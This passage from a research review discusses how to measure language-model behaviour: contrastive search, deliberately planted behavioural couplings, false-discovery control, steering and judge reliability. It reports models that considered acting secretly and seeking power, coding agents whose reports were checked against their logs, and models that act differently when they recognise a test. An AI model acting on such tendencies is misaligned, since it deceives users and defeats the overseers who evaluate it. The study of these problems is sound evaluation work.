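The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected. Unexpectedly, it also described itself as an AI without personal goals and supported human supervision more often than the original, which sometimes claimed to be a person or considered acting secretly and seeking power. Pope and colleagues suggest that the effects of DeepSeek's training on human feedback carried over to the distilled model. But the original is a base model, so training it on almost any assistant's answers might have had the same effect. Comparing the distilled model with a copy of the original trained on ordinary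 dialogues without the reasoning would distinguish the two explanations.

Knowledge editing succeeded by the usual measure, raising accuracy on the edited facts from .36 to .98. Scores on tests that compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after each statement changed by only .015 on average. But the edited model had an odd tendency to bring up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. In one context it turned film actors into exiles, political prisoners and victims of assassination, and the hypothesis describing this change had an AUC of .88 in that context. One of the ten edits had placed a man's last residence in Tirana, the Albanian capital, another had placed someone in Tajikistan, and a third concerned a Soviet missile. Spillover from these edits is a convincing explanation, and repeating the experiment with facts about another country, such as Portugal, would test it.

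When a sentence opened with a real person or institution, the model that had forgotten Harry Potter was more likely to leave blanks or give vague and wrong completions. None of the hypotheses about this mentioned Harry Potter. The effect is small. The highest AUC was .64, and the average of .59 is somewhat inflated because it includes only hypotheses that scored well enough to pass. The same hypotheses averaged .55 on answers from other contexts. The finding also depends on the discriminator. About ten hypotheses passed across the three collections with Qwen3-Next as the discriminator, two with GPT-5 Nano, and one with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A weak discriminator mostly misses real differences, so the lower counts do not refute the effect, but a researcher using a different discriminator might well have reported no effect.

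The zero in the table is the closest result to a null control. Pope and colleagues take it as a sign that the method does not invent differences. The result is consistent with that reading but is weak evidence for it. When no differences exist, a correct procedure at this setting would report one in at most one run in twenty, and three runs with no false reports are too few to establish that rate. The two models also did differ, so the method would have produced the same zero if it had missed a real difference. A proper control would run the whole search many times on two sets of answers from one unaltered model, which would be cheap at about nine cents per hypothesis.

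### Behaviours that arrive together

By checking the edited facts, a developer would have learned that the edits had worked, but nothing about Albania. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, show how a more serious side effect can stay hidden in the same way. They call two behaviours coupled if training a model to show one also brings out the other, and they deliberately created such couplings.

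The researchers first trained a model on 1,000 synthetic documents about a fictitious character, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. They then trained the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. The model then began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across three characters and two models (Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B), the behaviour left out of the questions and answers appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of responses to questions designed to elicit it. The rate was zero when the models were trained on only the documents or only the questions and answers.

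The effect was fairly specific. When the researchers trained Qwen on a similar behaviour instead, such as an interest in chemistry for a character who studies quantum mechanics, the untargeted behaviour stayed between 0 and 10 per cent, compared with 49 to 93 per cent after training on the behaviour coupled to it. Couplings could also form a chain. In another experiment, some documents linked the rubber-duck style to discouraging friendships, and others linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64 per cent of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky.

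However, the documents explicitly linked the two habits. One character prefers owls and acacia trees, and the instructions for writing its documents included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Another character studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Ordinary text seldom links habits so explicitly, and the models are small, so the experiments show that couplings can form but not how common they are. The evaluation also used only ten questions per behaviour, with ten answers to each.

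What contrastive search finds depends on the choice of prompts. Comparing the model before and after it was trained on text about Ducky would have found nothing, because neither behaviour had surfaced yet. A comparison after the second stage would have found the hostility to friendship only if some prompts involved friends, and a developer testing science explanations has no reason to include such prompts. The broad collections that Pope and colleagues use partly solve this problem. Developers could also use instructions to provoke the coupling between behaviours. When Hahm and colleagues merely instructed the model to show the targeted behaviour, the untargeted one appeared in 45 to 56 per cent of answers. A search could therefore run once under each of many such instructions before any further training.

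### Patterns that are not there

The main objection to contrastive search is that a language model asked to find a difference will report one, whether or not it is real. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) reports that models asked to explain the pattern in random number series often described patterns that the numbers did not fit. Comparing twenty answers from each of two models leaves plenty of room for similar errors, because a few proverbs or anecdotes will appear more often in one model's answers by chance.

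Held-out testing answers this part of the objection well. A chance pattern in the first 20 answers will not recur in new ones, so a hypothesis based on it will get an AUC near .5. This holds even if the proposing model and the discriminator tend to find the same spurious differences, because the test compares the scores with the texts' true authors, which a spurious difference cannot predict.

The test shows that the hypothesis as a whole helps to separate the models. A 100-word hypothesis may make five claims and pass because one of them is right. Pope and colleagues acknowledge this. They also don't test the final summary, in which GPT-5 groups the hypotheses into themes. One theme was that the edited model had become more likely to justify harm and deception. Several of the hypotheses behind it have AUCs of only .58 to .60, and a discriminator could instead have picked up the edited model's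 habit of turning prompts into questionnaires. The theme is worth following up but is not yet established. Splitting each hypothesis into single claims and testing them separately would take more tests, but it would show which ones hold.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, require hypotheses of that narrower sort. They study one target model at a time and look for patterns in its behaviour that are defined precisely enough to be counted. For example, a hypothesis might be that the model writes more than 100 words in over 20 per cent of its summaries of famous novels. They first estimated the false-discovery rate of existing search methods when a language model decides for itself what it has discovered. The estimates ranged from about .4 to .95, depending on the method.

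Their own method, DISCO, lets a language model keep proposing hypotheses and decide which of them deserve more queries. Ordinary p-values cope badly with this, because anyone who keeps collecting data until p falls below .05 will eventually succeed. DISCO therefore converts them into e-values. An e-value is a number that cannot be negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the hypothesis at fair odds. One conversion is

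E = κ p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the researchers fix beforehand. With κ = .5, a batch of queries with p = .01 gives E = 5, and a second batch with p = .04 gives 2.5. Because each batch consists of new data, the values can be multiplied, and the running total is 12.5. An unconvincing batch with p = .64 would then reduce it to 7.8.

At the end, a counterpart of the Benjamini-Hochberg rule accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(kα). K is the number of hypotheses tested, and α is the tolerated false-discovery rate. With K = 10 and α = .1, four hypotheses pass together if the fourth-largest e-value is at least 25. Earlier versions of the rule required researchers to fix K in advance. If they had allowed for 20 hypotheses and tested only 10, the threshold for accepting four would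 have been 50, and they would have missed real discoveries.

DISCO uses the number of hypotheses actually tested, which is safe only if that number does not depend on lucky results. The method therefore stops testing a hypothesis after a set number of batches or once its e-value is high enough, and the model that chooses what to test next sees only a rough band for each e-value and none of the answers. A variant that shows the model the answers has a looser guarantee, and the published results combine the two versions. The guarantee also requires that no false hypothesis reaches the upper limit. Madras and colleagues put the chance of one doing so at about 3 per cent on average.

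They compared the methods on two text tasks (when a model hedges less, and when its recipes are longer in French than in English) and three image tasks (for example, when a model draws cats of a certain colour). A discovery counted as confirmed if it reached p ≤ .05 on 100 new queries. The averages per run were as follows.

| Method | Text: reported | Text: confirmed | Images: reported | Images: confirmed |
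|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target model about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Agent that investigates freely | 7.5 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| The same agent, with the e-value rule | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Accepting any e-value above a fixed limit | 8.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

The first row adds to the evidence against self-reports. On the hedging task, fewer than one in eight of the target's statements about when it does not hedge proved correct. DISCO did far better than the free agent, although some of the gap may come from its prompts, which seem to have been stricter in requiring testable hypotheses. The last row weakens the case for the theory, because a simple cut-off without any guarantee did about as well. But in a simulation where true patterns were rare, the cut-off accepted too many false ones, and someone searching a new model does not know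 how rare true patterns will be.

DISCO's searches are precise but narrow. The researchers named the topic of each search, so DISCO could discover when a model hedges but would not have found hedging without being told to look for it. A pattern confirmed with one way of writing the queries may also fail with another, a question Madras and colleagues leave for later work.

### Differences that are hard to put into words

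In the methods above, a language model has to propose a difference before anyone can test it. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) leaves describing the differences in words until later. It takes about 80 million words of existing web pages, books, code and articles, and records the probability that each of two models assigns to every word in context, rather than comparing the models' answers.

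Each word is represented by 770 numbers, of which 768 describe the word in its context and two are the probabilities from the two models. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components, then expresses each list of numbers as a combination of about 50 out of 3,000 learned features. The researchers give the two probabilities extra weight so that the features reflect them. They keep a feature if, among the words that activate it most, the two models' median probabilities differ by more than .1 or by a factor of more than 2.7. For each feature kept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tries to describe what those words have in common.

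The features can be very narrow, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were", and they show differences that average scores hide. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 predict the text almost equally well overall, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 8.77 and 8.76. Yet comparisons between these two families produced the most features, with Llama predicting tabs and quotation marks better and OLMo predicting commas and other separators better. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicts the text much worse overall than its base version (13.9 against 9.9), but it does better on 17 of the 26 features that separate them, including many in narrative prose and set phrases.

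Tjuatja and Neubig find and select the features on the same text, so the differences need a test on new data. They chose eight strings identified through the features and had the two 13-billion-parameter models write 500 texts each without a prompt. Six of the strings were significantly more common in the output of the expected model, and all six would remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. A seventh, the "morrow" of the old spelling "to-morrow", did not occur in the sample, but in 5,000 further texts Llama produced it 20 times and OLMo never did. Models thus seem to reproduce in their own writing what they predict well in other people's, at least for single words and punctuation. Nobody has shown the same for habits such as caution, which no single string represents.

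Even this method keeps only differences that can be put into words. If Claude finds no common thread in a group and the researchers cannot supply a better label, they discard the feature. Some discarded features are surely noise, but others may be real regularities that are hard to describe. The classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained suggest that such regularities exist. They worked well even on shuffled words, probably by adding up many slight differences in word frequency that no short hypothesis could list. To measure how much the hypotheses miss, one could give a discriminator every validated hypothesis about a pair of models and compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the same answers.

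## What an instrument is checked against when human judgement is not the standard

Contrastive search can check a hypothesis against the record of which model wrote each answer, but a score meant to measure caution has no such answer key. The usual substitute is agreement with people, which is a poor test of an instrument designed to find what people miss. An instrument whose scores always matched readers' judgements would miss the same things they do, and a mismatch could mean either that it has found something new or that it is wrong. Having no outside criterion is worse, because the scores could then be consistent but unrelated to how a model behaves.

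Separating noticing a pattern from confirming it reduces the difficulty. Someone reading single answers would probably not notice that an edited model brings up Albania too often, but anyone told to look for the mentions can count them. People are then observing a defined behaviour rather than setting the standard for a good score. The raters in Contreras's study said whether an answer held back, and they could do this accurately whether or not the model resembled a person or pleased them. Human-likeness becomes the standard only when researchers treat a model's score as right because it is close to the human average.

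Human observers can also show that an automatic measure has failed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers. They used a judge model to help decide whether the log of an agent's actions supported the claims in its final report. Of 99 claims selected to cover the judge's different verdicts, the judge accepted 66 and the researchers, coding by hand, accepted 36. The two agreed on 55 (κ ≈ .19), so the researchers drew no conclusions from the judge's verdicts. This comparison depends little on taste, because a third person could check whether the log contains the action.

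### Five criteria

The next table compares five criteria that researchers have used or could use for instruments of this kind.

| Criterion | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Example from the earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of a defined behaviour | Observers can see the behaviour that the score describes | Whether the score is right about patterns that raters cannot see | People rated guardedness fairly reliably (.62), but self-reports did not match their ratings (−.14) |
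| Judge models | The score agrees with a reading of far more answers than people could rate | Whether that reading is correct | Self-reported responsiveness matched judges (.53) better than people (.18) |
| Countable properties of text | The score goes with an exact, repeatable fact about the output | Whether the count captures the construct | Self-reported verbosity barely correlated with word count (.12) |
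| Planted behaviours | The instrument detects a tendency that is known to be there | Whether it detects weaker tendencies that arise in ordinary training | Pope and colleagues recovered the planted persona in every run |
| Prediction of behaviour in new tasks | The score is useful outside the test | Why it predicts | Stated intentions predicted sycophancy in the same conversation (.47) but not in a separate one (−.07) |

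Agreement between two criteria is informative only if they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. A judge model's rating and a self-report both come from language models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a human rating and a word count.

Prediction is the most useful criterion for someone choosing a model, because it works even if nobody agrees on what the score means. In a promising case described by Lin, Ma and colleagues adapted a test of implicit associations to measure how positively or negatively a model responds to 5,000 neutral words. The scores correlated above .85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote, far higher than for any questionnaire discussed so far. However, word associations and the tone of a text are closely related, so predicting refusals from a caution score would be a bigger step.

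A score can also predict an outcome only because both depend on a third factor. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues imagine a new benchmark for general intelligence whose makers note that models good at other benchmarks also do well on it. All the benchmarks might just reflect how much computing power went into training. The same could happen to a caution score if larger models are both more cautious and better at describing themselves. Comparing models of similar ability would reduce this risk.

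### Networks of predictions

Psychologists faced a similar problem in measuring traits that nobody can observe directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of stated relations between the construct, other constructs and observable behaviour. A measure gains support when the data show these relations, and each additional relation is another test it could fail.

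Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers this approach to two alternatives. Borsboom's causal definition of validity seems too demanding for language models, since researchers have traced only fairly narrow behaviours to mechanisms inside them. The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that their approach gives little guidance on what the construct is.

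Under the procedure in the paper, researchers write down the network of expected relations before they build the test. For reasoning, a theory of human abilities predicts a positive relation with working memory, and other research suggests no relation with emotional intelligence. The researchers then build benchmarks for narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and check that independently built benchmarks for the same task agree. They combine the task scores into a reasoning score. If that score is positively related to working memory, this is convergent evidence, and if it is unrelated to emotional intelligence, this is discriminant evidence. Language models suit this procedure because researchers can easily give one model far more tests than a human volunteer would sit through.

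If a prediction fails, either the measure or the theory may be wrong, and the data alone are not enough to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. This makes sense for reasoning, where the human theory has strong support, but over-refusal has no comparable theory. Starting from human theories also risks the construct mismatch described earlier, although Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may turn out different.

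For guardedness, which Contreras measured with statements about caution and refusal, a network might begin with these predictions.

| Prediction | Result in Contreras's study |
|---|---|
| People see high-scoring models hold back more | −.14 over all prompts; +.35 on the four prompts meant to provoke caution, with an interval that includes zero |
| Judge models see the same | −.11 |
| High-scoring models refuse more borderline requests, but not more ordinary ones | Not tested |
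| The score is separate from verbosity, since a refusal can be short or long | Supported: the two factors correlated at .09 or less |
| An instruction to be careful raises both the score and the number of refusals | Not tested |

Because people and judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, the first two failures are stronger evidence against the questionnaire than against the idea that models differ in guardedness. How guardedness relates to deference is less clear, because the two were nearly independent in the factor analysis but not on the finished scales, where a tendency to agree may link them.

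A network written down in advance could also include a rule for which measure to discount when two conflict, as people's ratings and the count of refusal phrases do. Testing the network would take more than 25 models, because 25 would leave most of the predictions undecided.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

How many predictions must hold depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Lin sets this out in a dual-validity framework, which combines the psychometric tradition, concerned with what a score means, and the causal tradition, concerned with what an experiment allows researchers to conclude. Research on models needs the two together because the same answer is often both a measurement and an experimental outcome.

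Lin gives an example of how the causal side can fail. Researchers raised a product's price from \$5 to \$8 in a prompt to see how a model's simulated purchases would change. The model also inferred that competitors' prices and past prices were different. The resulting demand curve rose before it fell, because the experiment had changed more than the product's price. A test of guardedness has the same weakness if making a request sound riskier also changes who seems to be asking.

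Under the framework, stronger claims require more evidence. A researcher who uses a model only to classify text needs to show that it is accurate and that its classifications remain stable when the prompt changes slightly. Describing the model's own behaviour in psychological terms also requires evidence about the construct and controlled test conditions. A claim that the model simulates people further requires its answers to match human data, and a claim that it explains human thinking requires its internal processes to be informative about the human ones.

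Most of the instruments discussed here describe a model's own behaviour, so they do not need to produce human-like results. The evidence required depends on the claim. Saying that a model adds a disclaimer to 30 per cent of its answers to a set of prompts requires an accurate count and a representative set. Calling the model cautious implies that it will behave in related ways elsewhere, and supporting that claim requires a network of evidence connecting those behaviours.

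### Changing the model and watching the score

Researchers cannot make a volunteer slightly more cautious from the inside and then repeat the questionnaire. With a language model, they can attempt something close to this. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as descriptions of people who take risks and people who avoid them, and subtract the average activations:

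v = average(risk-taking texts) − average(risk-averse texts)

They then add a multiple of this direction v to the activations h while the model does something else:

h → h + αv

A positive α should make the model more risk-taking and a negative one less so. If a questionnaire measures a disposition that governs behaviour, the answers and the behaviour should change together.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, ran this test on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with the Columbia Card Task and a game in which the player pumps up a balloon for points and risks losing them. They measured self-report with a Big Five inventory, scored for the profile associated with risk-taking, and a questionnaire on willingness to take risks. Each model answered the questionnaires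 and played the games separately, so its answers could not prime its play.

Pushing the activations in any direction may change the output somewhat, so they also steered each model along eight random directions. They counted an effect only if it differed from the random average, in the intended direction, by more than 3.5 standard deviations of the random effects. They built the steering directions in nine ways, grouped below.

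| Source of the direction | Median effect on behaviour | Behavioural tests passed | Median effect on self-report | Self-report tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk attitudes or personality | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 16 of 16 | 1.8 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 11 of 16 | 6.9 (Big Five) and 33.4 (risk questionnaire) | 24 of 32 |

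Directions built from descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks. Only the game instructions changed both self-report and behaviour, and their effect on behaviour fell to 32 per cent of its original size when the researchers removed cues such as choosing larger quantities. When the researchers combined a direction that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report and reversed one of them, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases.

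An intervention can appear to validate a questionnaire that does not predict behaviour. Someone who steered a model using a description of a risk-taker and looked only at the questionnaire would have seen the expected change in 31 of 40 tests. The description and the questionnaire items are both texts about personality and probably share features, so the score may reflect those features rather than a disposition. Researchers need separate evidence that the intervention changed the behaviour the questionnaire is meant to predict.

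The behavioural criterion is also problematic because directions built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7 per cent of their effect in the other. These models may have no common disposition behind their choices in the two games, in which case "risk-taking" is too broad a name for either score. But this result applies only to the directions the researchers tried. A shared disposition might exist in a form that adding one direction does not affect, or only in larger models.

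A second study, *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), tested whether steering changes the intended score and leaves the others unchanged. The researchers asked eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probe scores. Each probe is a direction in the model's activations that separates, for example, answers written under an instruction to be happy from those written under an instruction to be sad. The probes had already passed a planted-state test, in which the researchers told a model to express one end of a scale, removed the instruction, and used the probe to score a new response. The score was higher for the high end than for the low end in all 32 combinations of model and concept.

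Steering along a probe changed the rating as predicted in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three in only 9 of the 32, and chance would give 8. On average, ratings favoured their own probe slightly more than expected by chance, but a happiness rating can't be used to measure happiness if it follows interest equally well.

Asking the question also disturbed what the researchers wanted to measure. After a rating question, the probe scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from those at the same point in an uninterrupted conversation. A question about the length of the last response moved them equally far. In the cases with a clear positive relation, the probe explained 13.6 per cent of the variance in ratings when the researchers read it after the question, and 2.0 per cent when they read it from the preceding response.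 The rating may therefore reflect a state that the question helped to create.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to a whole network of questionnaire subscales. The researchers steered models along directions for the subscales and checked whether other subscales moved as their correlations in people would predict. Several models showed the expected pattern, but the match was only weak in a separate run that used directions built another way (r = .14, p = .22).

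To validate a guardedness questionnaire by intervention, researchers would first need a change that makes a model refuse more borderline requests, as judged from its answers. The questionnaire score should then rise, and rise further with a stronger intervention, while verbosity scores stay about the same. Steering in random directions should have little effect. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) combines measures that would suit this test: a judge's rating of the trait, the position of the activations along the steering direction, and the model's actual choices. A valid questionnaire could still give a flat score. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering has less room to raise traits that training already favours, such as dependability, so the tests should include models that start low on guardedness.

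Researchers should also produce the change in more than one way, such as by steering and by further training, since each method may have side effects. Training, for example, can produce couplings like those Hahm and colleagues demonstrated. If the verbosity score rises after training for caution, the questionnaire may not be separating the two traits, or the model may really have become wordier, and counting words would show which. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so only the developer could steer most commercial models, but outside researchers can still plant a behaviour with a prompt.

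### Consistent judges that are wrong

All these checks depend on measurements that can be steady without being accurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judge models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each grade 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3 per cent. But their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only .275 and .340 respectively, and were on average 23 and 9.5 points too high.

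Exact repetition is easy to achieve. A judge that gave every answer 80 points would be perfectly consistent, and a temperature of zero makes nearly any model repeat itself. The human raters in this study agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of .967, so noisy ratings cannot explain the judges' poor results. That agreement is unusually high for open-ended answers, so the study should be repeated with other raters. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and the correlations may not apply to stronger judges grading better text. Consistency still differs from accuracy whatever the model's size, and the stability filter that Zhao and colleagues applied to agents' behaviour also cannot establish accuracy.

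### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may answer it differently from an ordinary request. Lin points out that published questionnaire items can appear word for word in training data, so a model may answer consistently because it has seen the items before. The evidence of recognition described earlier also concerns questionnaires, but behavioural tests have the same weakness. The card game is a published psychological task, and many refusal tests consist of requests that few users would make.

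An instrument can look more valid than it is when the model recognises that it is being tested. For example, a model might become more careful whenever a prompt resembles a safety test. If both the instrument and the criterion it is checked against resemble safety tests, the model will be careful in both and the scores will agree, but this agreement is weak evidence of how the model treats its users.

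One remedy is to check the instrument against ordinary use. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed sessions from developers working on their own projects, and researchers could check whether traits inferred from benchmark runs still hold in those sessions. However, the tasks would also differ, so any difference in behaviour would be hard to interpret. For a closer comparison, researchers could take real requests, reword half of them to look like test items without changing the task, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes.

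### What counts as one respondent

In human psychology, the obvious unit of study is the person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues note that researchers sometimes treat a language model as an individual, sometimes as a whole distribution of answers, and sometimes as many respondents, created by giving it personas. The right unit depends on the question, since comparing models requires many models and studying how one model behaves requires many prompts. The two approaches can give different results. For example, neuroticism scores predicted risk-taking between models but not within them.

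Using the wrong unit exaggerates the evidence. If n observations in a group correlate with one another at ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. Thirty runs of one model with a correlation of .9 are worth about 1.1. Lin warns against treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 participants for this reason. Related models raise the same problem. In an invented sample of 25 models from five families of five, a correlation of .5 within families would reduce the 25 to about 8. The position paper mentions a public leaderboard of roughly 4,500 models, many of which derive from very few pretrained ones, so a large sample may contain little independent variety.

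The population also changes quickly. Lin writes that evidence of reliability expires with each new version, since an update can alter the answers to identical prompts. This is a sensible precaution, but the scores do not always change. In one study Lin cites, GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable for about four months and across two versions. Even a stable score would not be enough, because its relation to the behaviour could have changed. Publishing an instrument can also shorten its useful life, since later models may train on its items.

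Sühr, Dorner and colleagues suggest that researchers may need methods that stay valid without a fixed population of models. Planted behaviours and interventions are useful for this because they let researchers compare a model with an altered copy of itself. A developer could repeat this comparison on every new version before relying on the old calibration, but norms that compare one model with others would still need a new sample of models.
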